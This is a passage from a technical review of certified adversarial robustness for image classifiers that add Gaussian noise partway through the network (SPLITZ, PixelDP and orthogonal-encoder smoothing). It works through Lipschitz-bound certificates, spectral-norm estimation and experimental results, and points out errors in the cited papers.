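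Zhong and Tandon choose σ in advance and train the first part to have a small constant. They suggest that keeping this constant at or below 1 may be what increases the certified radius. At a fixed σ, a smaller L raises σ/L. But if training merely shrinks the first part's output, it affects the votes in the same way as adding more noise. Suppose p = 0.99 at an effective input noise of 0.5, which gives a radius of 1.16. Halving the first part's output raises the effective input noise to 1, and the radius grows only if p stays above 0.88. If the second part has a flat decision boundary, p falls to exactly this value because the signal is now half as far from the boundary, and the radius stays at 1.16. To increase the radius, training has to change the function itself, for example by reducing the worst-case amplification while keeping the classes equally far apart at the split point.

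Zhong and Tandon's training loss penalises the local constant only when it is above a threshold. In one experiment, they tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on handwritten digits with σ = 0.75. If the constants had ended up at these thresholds, the effective input noise would have ranged from 2.5 for the lowest threshold to 1.07 for the highest. Yet certified accuracy differed by less than two percentage points at every radius from 0.5 to 2.5. The threshold of 0.7 did slightly better than 0.3 at every radius except 2.5. Zhong and Tandon interpret this as a trade-off in which smaller constants help at large radii, as more noise does in ordinary smoothing. The differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, especially as the comparison lists the thresholds and not the constants that training reached.

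Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, had already argued that the scale of the first part is irrelevant. They also add noise inside the network, after a first part they call the encoder. Its layers are orthogonal, so they preserve all distances and the encoder's constant is 1. They argue that an encoder with a larger constant L could not give a better radius, since multiplying the input by L and then applying an orthogonal encoder gives an equivalent result.

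Zeng and colleagues are right about scale, but they assert the equivalence without proving it, and it does not hold in general. An encoder that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.1 is not three times an orthogonal encoder, because an orthogonal encoder scales both directions equally. It is three times some encoder with a constant of 1, which is enough to show that scale alone brings no benefit, but not that orthogonal encoders can do as well as all others. They themselves suggest that restricting the encoder to be orthogonal may limit what it can express.

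### Where scale does matter

The rescaling argument applies to a finished network, but two versions of the same function can develop differently during training. Multiplying a layer's weights by c divides their gradient by c, as Dinh and colleagues show, so an ordinary gradient step changes these weights by a proportion that is c² times smaller. The next layer's weights are divided by c, so their proportional change is c² times larger. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) studies this effect for single units. It notes that the two versions would keep computing the same function throughout training if the update rule scaled each layer's updates by the same factor as its weights.

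Training under noise also requires a limit on L. Without one, if σ is fixed, the network can enlarge the first part's output until the noise is negligible. Accuracy under noise would then be high, but L would also have grown, so the certified radii would be tiny. Only the limit's size relative to σ matters, so a limit of 5 with σ = 2.5 has the same effect as a limit of 0.5 with σ = 0.25.

In the first part, Zhong and Tandon use the clipped ReLU, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) to obtain smaller local bounds. If a unit stays at zero or at its ceiling for every perturbation considered, its output does not change, so the local bound can leave it out. With this activation, rescaling by c preserves the function only if the ceiling is also multiplied by c. For example, with a ceiling of 1, a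 unit that receives 0.8 outputs 0.8. If its input doubles, its output should double to 1.6 but reaches only 1.

Huang and colleagues train each unit's output ceiling along with the weights. Zhong and Tandon fix the ceiling at 1 for all datasets, which makes scale matter in training. Because no unit can output more than 1, the noise has a fixed size relative to the range of the signal. The ratio of σ to the ceiling is a second scale-free quantity alongside σ/L, and changing σ alone changes both.

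Removing the ceiling on a network's activations can substantially reduce its accuracy. MobileNetV2 normally has a ceiling of 6, which Nagel and colleagues removed before rescaling because each channel would otherwise have needed its own. This lowered their network's accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. *Weight Equalizing Shift Scaler-Coupled Post-training Quantization* (2020) reports much larger drops for other pretrained copies, from 70.60% to 55.45% for MobileNetV1 and from 71.87% to 64.90% for MobileNetV2.

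### Quantities that survive rescaling

Rescaling the output of a network's first part doesn't change the ratio of that part's local Lipschitz constant to its global one. In a toy example by Zhong and Tandon, the first layer multiplies three coordinates by 2, 2 and 1, then applies clipped ReLUs with a ceiling of 1. The input is (1, −1, 0), and each coordinate can change by up to 0.1. The first unit stays above the ceiling and the second below zero, so only the third can vary, and the local bound is 1 while the global bound is 2. Multiplying the weights and the ceiling by 10 raises the bounds to 10 and 20, and their ratio is still one half. If the original weights are instead divided by 10 and the ceiling stays at 1, the first unit falls below the ceiling and can vary too. Both bounds are then 0.2, so the local bound is no tighter than the global one.

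Rescaling a layer multiplies all its singular values by a common factor, so their relative spread is also unchanged. The noise sensitivity that Arora and colleagues defined for a layer is scale-free for the same reason. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes Scaman and Virmaux's refinement of the product bound, which uses two quantities that rescaling also leaves unchanged: the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest, and the directions of the singular vectors.

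Moving a factor from one layer to another also doesn't change the gap between the product bound and the constant of the whole network. In the earlier example of two misaligned layers, the first layer multiplies a pair of coordinates by 3 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. The product bound is 9 and the true constant is 0.3. Moving a factor of 10 from the second layer to the first changes their constants from 3 and 3 to 30 and 0.3, but leaves the bound and the true constant unchanged.

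Rescaling preserves the spread and the gap only if all units in a layer share the same factor. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that each hidden unit can have its own factor, which multiplies its incoming weights and bias and divides its outgoing weights. In the example above, with a factor of 0.1 for the first unit and 3 for the second, the first layer multiplies both coordinates by 0.3 and the second layer leaves them unchanged. Neither layer has any spread now, and the product bound is 0.3, which is exact.

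Part of a measured gap between layers can therefore come from how the network is written down. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) argues that a good bound should be the same for all equivalent versions of a network and easy to compute. Its bound concerns changes to the weights, but the argument also applies to changes in the input. The smallest product bound over all rescalings is valid for every version, although finding it takes extra computation.

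Rescaling the units at the split point by different factors changes the votes unless the standard deviation of each unit's noise is rescaled to match. If every unit receives equally strong noise, as in Zhong and Tandon's method, the relative sizes of the units affect the result, and no single change to σ can undo this.

The second part's error rate at a given effective input noise is also unchanged by a common rescaling, and it is the most relevant quantity for choosing a split point. To compare two split points, one would set σ at each to the same multiple of the corresponding first part's constant and count how often the second part returns the right class. The layer with the larger constant in a measured profile could turn out to be the better or the worse split point.

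## The certificate for a network split in two

For an input x, a split network with first part f₁, second part f₂ and Gaussian noise Z of standard deviation σ predicts the class c with the highest probability

P(f₂(f₁(x) + Z) = c).

Zhong and Tandon define their classifier this way, but call the two parts f_L and f_R (left and right). A network of K layers has K + 1 possible split points. If the first part is empty, the noise is added to the image, which is ordinary randomized smoothing. If the second part is empty, the noise is added to the final class scores.

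### PixelDP, the first version

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, proposed networks of this kind under the name PixelDP. Differential privacy is a theory for protecting personal records in databases. A randomized computation is private in this sense if changing one record hardly changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They call a computation A private for perturbations up to length r if, for all images x and x′ at most r apart and every set S of outputs,

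P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

The numbers ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee, which is stronger when they are small. (Here δ is a probability, not a perturbation.)

Adding enough noise to the first part's output makes it private. How much is enough depends on the sensitivity of the first part, which for Euclidean distances is its global Lipschitz constant L. Gaussian noise suffices, for ε up to 1, if its standard deviation is

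σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · L · r/ε.

Doubling either the sensitivity or the perturbation length therefore doubles the noise required.

The second part needs no Lipschitz bound, because anything computed from a private output is also private. If two images produce nearly the same distribution of noisy values at the split point, they also produce nearly the same distribution of anything computed from those values.

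To obtain a certificate, PixelDP gives each class a score between 0 and 1, averages the scores over the noise and predicts the class with the highest average. The inequality for probabilities also holds for these averages. Let s_A be the highest average at x and s_B the second highest. At any x′ within distance r, the average for class A is at least (s_A − δ)/e^ε, and every other average is at most e^ε·s_B + δ. The prediction therefore cannot change if

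s_A > e^(2ε) · s_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and s_B = 0.2, for example, s_A has to exceed 0.68. The certified radius at a given σ is the largest r for which some ε and δ satisfy both this condition and the noise formula. Because the averages are estimated by sampling, Lecuyer and colleagues replace them with confidence bounds, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

### Where the noise can go

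Lecuyer and colleagues describe four places to add the noise, including the image itself, where the sensitivity is 1 and needs no calculation. If the noise is added after the first layer, the sensitivity is that layer's spectral norm. Adding it deeper in the network requires a bound on several layers together, and multiplying their sensitivities gives looser and looser bounds. They also consider batch normalization unsuitable for such bounds, so they generally recommend adding the noise early.

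The fourth place to add noise is inside an autoencoder, a separate network trained to reproduce its input. The noise enters after the autoencoder's first convolution, and the autoencoder passes the reproduced image to an ordinary classifier. The rest of the autoencoder and the entire classifier then belong to the second part, so the guarantee covers them without any change to the classifier's structure. Lecuyer and colleagues did this with Inception-v3, a large pretrained ImageNet classifier, and trained the combined network for another 20,000 steps with the autoencoder's weights fixed.

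No skip connection may carry information around the noise, wherever the noise is added. Suppose the noise is added after the first layer, but a skip connection also carries the clean image to a later layer. The second part of the network could then ignore the noisy values and classify the clean image. All votes would agree, and the formula would give a large radius, even if a tiny perturbation could change the answer.

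Skip connections that lie entirely before or entirely after the noise cause no problem. In a standard ResNet, the first convolution comes before the first skip connection, so noise can safely be added directly after that convolution. The network can also be split inside a residual block if both paths receive noise. The first part's output then consists of both paths together. If the branch has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 and the skip connection carries the block's input unchanged, the constant of the pair is at most √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12. Multiplying this by the constant of any layers before the block gives a bound for the whole first part.

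### Carrying the radius back to the input

PixelDP's certificates are valid but much smaller than they could be. Suppose σ = 0.5 and L = 1. Suppose also that each run gives a score of 1 to the class it returns and 0 to all others, so the average scores are vote shares. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the largest radius that meets PixelDP's conditions is about 0.28. The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of 1.16 for the same shares.

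That formula holds for any base classifier, so it can be applied to f₂ alone, with f₁(x) as its input. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. In its general form, the radius at the split point is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If only p_A is known, the runner-up could have all the remaining probability, and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Knowing p_B can give a much larger certified radius when the votes are spread over many classes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the general formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the shorter one gives 0.13.

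R is a distance between outputs of the first part, but an adversary changes the image. Zeng and colleagues proved that the certified radius for the image is at least

R/L,

where L is the global Lipschitz constant of the first part. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let x′ be any input with ‖x′ − x‖ < R/L.
2. The first part amplifies this change at most L times, so ‖f₁(x′) − f₁(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ < R.
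3. The point f₁(x′) therefore lies within the radius R around f₁(x), where the majority vote cannot change.

The theorem mistakenly gives L as the Lipschitz constant of the second part, but the proof correctly uses the constant of the first part. The second part returns a class label, which jumps at every decision boundary, so it generally has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The result also follows from the link between smoothing and Lipschitz constants that Brau and colleagues describe. In a split network, Φ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the point where the noise enters. The first part of the network has a constant of at most L, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) has a constant of at most L/σ as a function of the image. It therefore stays above zero for every perturbation of x shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/L, where p_A is evaluated at x.

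At the last possible split point, the formula reproduces the margin certificate. Suppose there are two classes, whose final scores differ by a margin M before noise is added. The difference between the two noise values has standard deviation √2·σ, so the leading class wins with probability Φ(M/(√2·σ)). The radius at the split point is σ times Φ⁻¹ of this probability, or M/√2, and dividing by L gives the radius for the image, M/(√2·L). The noise level cancels out, so one run of the network gives exactly the radius that sampling would estimate. Splits in the middle of the network thus lie between the margin certificate and ordinary smoothing.

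The argument works for any second part with a certified radius at f₁(x). *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses it without smoothing. The paper models the outputs of a pretrained encoder as a mixture of Gaussian clusters and derives a radius for a classifier built on that mixture. It uses the encoder's local Lipschitz constant to convert this radius into one at the input.

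### Why a local constant limits the radius

A first part may amplify changes near a particular image far less than its global constant allows. Zhong and Tandon therefore use the local constant L(x, γ). As with the margin certificate, the proof then covers only perturbations of length at most γ, so for any γ the certified radius is at least

min{R/L(x, γ), γ}.

The proof is the same as before, except that x′ must also lie within γ of x, where the local constant applies. It compares x′ only with x, so a constant measured from the fixed point x is sufficient. Each γ gives a valid certificate, and one can choose the best:

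max over γ ≥ 0 of min{R/L(x, γ), γ}.

Without the limit γ, the formula would fail even on the earlier example f₁(t) = max(0, 10t) with x = −1. Let R = 1.163. For γ = 0.5, the local constant is 0, so R/L(x, γ) is infinite. But moving to t = 1 changes the output by 10, which is more than R. With the limit, the certified radius for this γ is 0.5.

A larger γ gives a better radius here. For γ = 1.116, the neighbourhood extends slightly into the sloping part and the local constant is 1.04, so R/L(x, γ) is also 1.116. This is the best possible radius, because the output has moved by exactly R at that distance. With the global constant of 10, the certified radius would be only 0.116.

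In general, the two terms in the minimum move in opposite directions. As γ grows, L(x, γ) can only stay the same or rise, so R/L(x, γ) can only stay the same or fall. The best γ is therefore where the two terms meet. Suppose σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, so that R = 1.163, and suppose the local constant has the following values:

| γ | L(x, γ) | R/L(x, γ) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
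| 2.2 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 2.6 | 0.60 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

At γ = 2.0 the size of the neighbourhood limits the radius, and at the two larger values the local constant does. No other γ can do noticeably better than 2.2. A smaller γ limits the radius to less than 2.2. With a larger γ, the local constant is still at least 0.53, so the radius is at most 2.19.

### Computing a certificate

Zhong and Tandon call their method SPLITZ. For an input x, its certification algorithm works as follows:

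1. Add noise to f₁(x) and run the sampling procedure of ordinary smoothing on the second part. It either abstains or returns a class A and a lower bound p_A on its probability.
2. Compute R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
3. Search for a good γ and compute an upper bound on L(x, γ).
4. Return A with the radius min{R/L(x, γ), γ}, using the upper bound for L(x, γ).

Because the noise is added at the split point, one can compute f₁(x) once and reuse it for every noisy copy. Zeng and colleagues adopted the construction mainly to avoid recomputing f₁(x). Zhong and Tandon draw 100,000 copies to estimate p_A for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but 10,000 for ImageNet. The smaller number limits R to about 3.2σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000 copies.

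Trying many values of γ does not weaken the confidence level, because R is determined by the votes and does not depend on γ. If R is valid and the bounds on the local constant are proven, the certificates for all values of γ are valid. The whole procedure therefore fails with a probability of at most α.

Zhong and Tandon give two ways to find γ. The binary search starts with a range of possible values and tests the one in the middle. If R/L(x, γ) is larger than γ, the neighbourhood is limiting the radius and the search continues in the upper half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the lower half. Starting from a range of 0 to 4, nine halvings locate the best γ to within 0.01, but each requires a new bound on the local constant. (A computed bound can jump as γ grows, in which case the two terms may never be exactly equal. Keeping the largest radius found so far avoids any difficulty.)

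The one-step search is quicker. It starts with some γ and averages the local constants at that γ over the images to be classified. Dividing R by this average gives a second value, γ′. The search then recalculates the constant at γ′ and divides R by the result to get the final γ. For example, an average of 0.45 gives γ′ = 1.163/0.45 ≈ 2.6. If the recalculated constant is 0.60, the final γ is 1.163/0.60 ≈ 1.94. The certified radius for the image in the table is then 1.94, because the image's local constant at this γ is at most 0.50. The binary search would have found about 2.19.

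Zhong and Tandon consider the one-step search sufficient in practice. They plotted the certified radius and the local constant against γ for ten random CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, and both levelled off as γ grew. Where the constant is nearly flat, γ need not be precise, as long as it is large enough not to limit the radius itself. Ten images from one model are limited evidence that this holds generally, but a poor choice of γ only reduces the certified radius.

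### What makes the certificate valid

An underestimated Lipschitz constant can make the certificate false, so the value of L in the final formula has to be a proven upper bound for the image in question and for the γ in use.

The averages in the one-step search are therefore suitable only for choosing γ. Suppose the average local constant is 0.5, but one image has a constant of 1.0. With R = 1.163, using the average would give this image a radius of up to 2.33, although the proof supports only 1.16. Zhong and Tandon's algorithm computes the bound at the final γ before taking the minimum. The certificate is valid if this step uses the image itself, not an average over several images.

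Lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from sampled perturbations or gradients are unsuitable too. If the constant is underestimated, drawing more noise samples makes R more precise, but R is still divided by a constant that is too small.

The bound also has to cover every step applied to the image before the noise is added. Many classifiers first divide the pixel values by a fixed standard deviation. If this is 0.25, the division multiplies all distances by 4, so a bound that covers only the later steps must be multiplied by 4. Some networks instead standardize each image by its own mean and standard deviation, so the amplification varies between images. Lecuyer and colleagues removed this per-image standardization from their networks because PixelDP uses one sensitivity for all inputs.

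### Smoothing features with noise at the input

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a similar name, but it adds Gaussian noise to the image and averages the resulting features, the list of numbers that an encoder computes to describe the image. The guarantee limits how far a perturbation can turn the direction of this averaged feature vector away from that of the clean image's features.

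They measure the change in direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The encoder scales every feature vector to length 1. Let C be the average cosine similarity between the features of noisy copies of x and those of x itself, and let S = (1 + C)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. For every perturbation of length at most r, the cosine similarity between the averaged features of the perturbed image and the clean features of x is at least

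2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1,

provided that r is less than σΦ⁻¹(S).

This bound follows from the same property of Gaussian smoothing as before. S is the average over the noise of a quantity between 0 and 1, so Φ⁻¹(S) can fall by at most r/σ when the image moves by r. Converting this limit back to a cosine gives the bound. The averaged vector may be shorter than 1, but rescaling it to length 1 can only increase a positive similarity. For example, if σ = 0.5 and C = 0.9, then S is 0.95, and the similarity stays above 0.5 for every perturbation of length up to about 0.49.

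A guarantee about features does not automatically extend to the prediction, because a complicated second part could respond strongly to a small change in direction. Xia and colleagues therefore extend it only to simple final steps, such as choosing the caption whose feature vector is most similar to that of the image. For this step they calculate a threshold t from the clean image and the candidate captions. The choice cannot change while the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features stays above t, which gives a certified radius of

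σ · (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + t)/2)).

In the example, a threshold of 0.8 gives a radius of about 0.18. The encoder needs no Lipschitz bound, so the method can use large pretrained encoders unchanged, but every noisy copy has to pass through the encoder. A split network requires a Lipschitz bound on its first part, but that part runs only once per image. The certificate covers the split network's prediction however complicated the second part is.

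## Bounding the first part, and how this limits where the split can go

A split network's certificate requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the first part, and a loose bound makes the certified radius smaller. One can get a bound by multiplying spectral norms, by building layers whose constant is 1 whatever their weights, or by examining the first part separately around each image.

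### Multiplying spectral norms

The product bound requires the spectral norm of every layer in the first part. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a matrix W by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose Wᵀ. Each round multiplies the vector's component along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the vector gradually aligns with the direction that has the largest value. The estimate is the factor by which W stretches the final vector, so it can't exceed the spectral norm, which is the largest such factor for any vector. Convergence is slow if other singular values are close to the largest.

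Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, propose a method that approaches the norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing W by WᵀW squares all the singular values. After t such steps they have been raised to the power m = 2^t, and taking the Frobenius norm and then the m-th root gives the bound

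‖W‖ ≤ (s₁^(2m) + s₂^(2m) + …)^(1/(2m)),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of the original W. The largest term dominates the sum more strongly at every step.

Suppose W has one singular value of 3 and 99 singular values of 2.7, and power iteration starts with equal parts in all 100 directions:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | 27.03 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 4.81 |
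| 4 | 2.72 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 2.74 | 3.00 |

Stopping after four steps of power iteration would make the certified radius 10% too large, and the certificate could be false. With three such layers, the radius would be about a third too large. Four steps of Gram iteration would make the radius 5% too small, but the certificate would be valid. Each Gram step takes more computation, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues reduce this computation with the theory of circulant matrices, which describe convolutions with wrap-around borders and are easy to handle after a Fourier transform. The bound is also differentiable, so a training loss can include it.

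Underestimating the norms can also ruin training. Huang and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional and two dense layers on CIFAR-10, using a loss that depends on a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. With two rounds of power iteration from a random start at each training step, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 was only 0.5%, although 69.0% of the images withstood an attack. Training had presumably lowered the estimates without lowering the norms. Certified accuracy rose to 46.0% with five rounds and 51.6% with ten. It reached 54.3% with only two rounds when power iteration started from the vector saved in the previous pass over the data instead of a random one.

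To evaluate a trained network, Huang and colleagues repeat the rounds until the vector changes by no more than 0.001 per round, which took 137 rounds on average for one of the dense layers. This makes a large error unlikely, but the result is still an estimate from below. Zhong and Tandon use five rounds when training on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and two on ImageNet. They do not say how many they use for certification, where a small number would be unsafe.

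Zeng and colleagues criticise power iteration for a different reason, arguing that the few rounds used in practice give loose bounds and therefore weak guarantees. But too few rounds underestimate the Lipschitz constant, which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

Even when each layer's spectral norm is exact, the product bound is loose if consecutive layers amplify different directions. A first part with only one linear layer avoids this problem, because the product then has a single factor.

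### Orthogonal layers

Zeng and colleagues build the first part from orthogonal layers, whose Lipschitz constant is always 1, so they do not need to estimate any norms. Keeping the layers orthogonal is difficult because training changes their weights. A penalty in the training loss brings the layers close to orthogonal but does not guarantee orthogonality. Making a convolution's reshaped kernel orthogonal does not make the full convolution orthogonal.

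The Cayley transform solves the problem by turning unrestricted weights into an orthogonal matrix. It starts with a matrix A that satisfies Aᵀ = −A, which one can obtain from any square matrix W as W − Wᵀ. With I for the identity matrix, the transform is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

To check that Q is orthogonal, multiply it by its transpose:

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors can change places, so the product reduces to I. For example, let A have rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Then Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Replacing 0.5 with another number in both rows of A changes the angle, but Q is still a rotation.

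The full matrix of a convolution is too large to invert at every training step. The Fourier transform again makes the problem manageable:

1. Transform the kernel and the input, which gives a small matrix and a vector for each frequency.
2. Subtract from each matrix its conjugate transpose (the version of the transpose used for complex numbers).
3. Apply the Cayley transform to each result and multiply it by the input vector at that frequency.
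4. Transform the products back.

Zeng and colleagues explain this construction, which comes from Trockman and Kolter, but they built their own layers with code from Su and colleagues, who factorize the convolution differently.

The activation function also has to keep the constant at 1 without discarding too much of the signal. Zeng and colleagues use GroupSort, which divides the values into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. Sorting keeps all the values and so preserves the vector's length, whereas a ReLU sets every negative value to zero. GroupSort also preserves the length of the gradient, which makes it easier to train many consecutive layers.

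GroupSort can still map two different inputs to the same output. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become (1, 2). Zeng and colleagues describe their encoder as preserving all distances, but with this activation it is only guaranteed not to increase them, which is enough for the certificate.

Skip connections must also change, because adding a branch F(x) to its input x can double a perturbation even if F has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Zeng and colleagues replace the sum with the weighted average αF(x) + (1 − α)x, using a learned weight α between 0 and 1. The average then has a constant of at most α + (1 − α) = 1.

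With these components, the bound stays at 1 however deep the first part is. Zeng and colleagues therefore could move the split through a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without any growth in the bound. Splitting later makes certification faster, since fewer layers have to process the noisy copies, but it lowered both accuracy and the average certified radius:

| Share of layers made orthogonal | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at σ = 0.5 | ACR at σ = 0.5 |
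|---|---|---|---|
| 1/18 | 93.15% | 68.89% | 0.562 |
| 5/18 | 91.26% | 68.09% | 0.561 |
| 9/18 | 86.92% | 66.68% | 0.533 |
| 13/18 | 79.40% | 62.14% | 0.485 |

Accuracy without noise fell by almost 14 percentage points. Because this accuracy does not depend on any certificate, the loss must come from the constrained layers themselves. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons: deep orthogonal networks are hard to train without batch normalization, and limiting every layer's constant to 1 restricts what the encoder can compute. A known constant thus removes the problem of loose bounds, but a long first part still lowers accuracy.

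### A separate bound for each image

Huang and colleagues obtain a smaller bound by leaving out units that cannot change near a given image. Zhong and Tandon use their method for the first part of SPLITZ. For an image x and perturbations of length up to γ, it works as follows:

1. Compute an interval that contains every possible value of each unit before its activation, layer by layer.
2. Mark a unit as fixed if its whole interval lies at or below zero, or at or above the ceiling of its clipped ReLU. Its output is then constant.
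3. Delete the row that computes each fixed unit and the column that passes its output on to the next layer.
4. Multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

For a first part with s linear layers, Zhong and Tandon write the result as

L(x, γ) ≤ ‖W_s I_(s−1)‖ · ‖I_(s−1) W_(s−1) I_(s−2)‖ · … · ‖I₁W₁‖.

Here I_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that can vary and a 0 for each fixed unit. If an activation follows the last layer, the rows of W_s for fixed units can also be removed. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting bound never exceeds the product bound, because deleting rows or columns cannot increase a spectral norm.

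The three-input example from the discussion of rescaling shows the calculation. Its first layer multiplies the input (1, −1, 0) by 2, 2 and 1, and each coordinate can change by up to 0.1. In Zhong and Tandon's full version, a second layer adds up the outputs of the clipped ReLUs. The intervals after the first layer are 1.8 to 2.2, −2.2 to −1.8 and −0.1 to 0.1, so with a ceiling of 1 only the third unit's output can vary. Deleting the other two units leaves each layer with a norm of 1, so the local bound is 1 × 1 = 1. Without deletions, the first layer has a norm of 2 and the second, with weights (1, 1, 1), has a norm of √3, which gives a product bound of 2√3 ≈ 3.46. Zhong and Tandon mistakenly give this bound as 4. The true global constant is 3, which the network reaches when all three units are between zero and their ceilings.

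The local bound's advantage disappears as γ grows. When the first part is only the first layer and its activations, the first two units stay fixed for γ up to 0.5, and the local bound is 1. Just above 0.5, the first unit can fall below its ceiling, and the local bound jumps to 2, the same as the global bound. If the radius at the split point is 0.4, the local bound certifies a radius of 0.4 at the input, while the global bound certifies only 0.2. But if the radius at the split point is 1.163, both certify 0.58.

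The bounding method causes part of this jump. No perturbation of the input (1, −1, 0), whatever its size, changes the output of this first part by more than the perturbation's length, so the true local constant measured from that input is 1 for every γ. The reduced matrices bound the amplification between any two points in the neighbourhood, although a certificate only needs to compare points with x.

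The intervals also become less exact with depth, because simple interval propagation treats units as if they varied independently. Suppose two units in the first layer both equal x, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other, with no activation in between. The result is always 0, but interval propagation gives −0.2 to 0.2. With wider intervals, the method can mark fewer units as fixed.

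Training can make the local bound more useful. Huang and colleagues first applied it to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with global bounds using others' methods, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the local bound from the start gave 54.3%. They report removing more than 45% of rows and columns from weight matrices. Larger perturbations, such as the length-2 perturbations Zhong and Tandon consider on handwritten digits, leave fewer units fixed in any given network.

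Unlike a spectral norm, a local bound requires a new calculation for every image. Huang and colleagues save time by first checking the global bound and running an attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, the global bound already certified 51.0% of test images, and 35.2% were misclassified under attack, leaving 13.8% that needed a local bound. This shortcut works for testing whether each image reaches a particular radius. A method that reports the radius itself, such as SPLITZ, can still improve on the global bound for images that the shortcut would skip.

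### Training the first part

Zhong and Tandon train both parts together by minimizing

(1 − λ) · (average classification loss under noise) + λ · (average of max(θ, L(x, γ))).

The first term measures how well the second part still classifies the training images when noise is added to the first part's output. The second term penalises large local constants, using the bound described above. A weight λ between 0 and 1 balances the two terms. It falls during training from 0.8 to 0.4 on handwritten digits, from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.9 to 0.7 on ImageNet, so the classification term gradually counts for more.

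Zhong and Tandon expect accuracy to suffer if training reduces the constant too far, so lowering an image's local bound below the threshold θ does not reduce the loss further. With θ = 0.5, an image with a local bound of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the average, but one with a bound of 0.3 adds 0.5.

Zhong and Tandon call θ learnable but set it to 0.5 in their experiments. Lowering θ never increases this loss and often reduces it, so training θ with this loss would keep lowering the threshold until it no longer protected any image.

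The choice of θ made little difference in the experiment on handwritten digits described earlier. In the same setting (σ = 0.75), the size of the neighbourhood used in training mattered slightly more:

| Training γ | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.7% | 89.6% | 64.0% | 42.7% |
| 1 | 94.1% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 88.6% | 60.5% | 38.0% |

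The smallest neighbourhood gave the best results at every radius, including radii 25 times larger than the neighbourhood. A smaller γ leaves more units fixed, which makes the penalty milder for the same weights. This suggests that a milder constraint on the first part was better here, although the differences are small and each value comes from a single run.

Local bounds also gave higher certified accuracy than global ones in Zhong and Tandon's comparison. This is largely to be expected for a given trained network, because the local bound never exceeds the global one and so, with a good choice of γ, can never certify less. The size of the gain is more interesting, but they report it only as curves.

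Zhong and Tandon also tried ordinary smoothing with a penalty that pushed the first convolution towards orthogonality. On handwritten digits, this reached 33.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0, compared with 62.3% for SPLITZ. They conclude that the orthogonal layer has less effect than the local constraint. But an orthogonal layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas the SPLITZ loss pushes the constant towards 0.5, which doubles the effective input noise at the same σ. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the difference in accuracy comes from the type of constraint or the amount of noise.

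### How far into the network the split can go

Zhong and Tandon tested three split points in LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits with σ = 0.75:

| Split after | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First affine layer | 94.1% | 88.8% | 79.0% | 62.3% |
| Second affine layer | 89.7% | 81.0% | 68.0% | 51.0% |
| Third affine layer | 84.4% | 75.6% | 63.6% | 49.4% |

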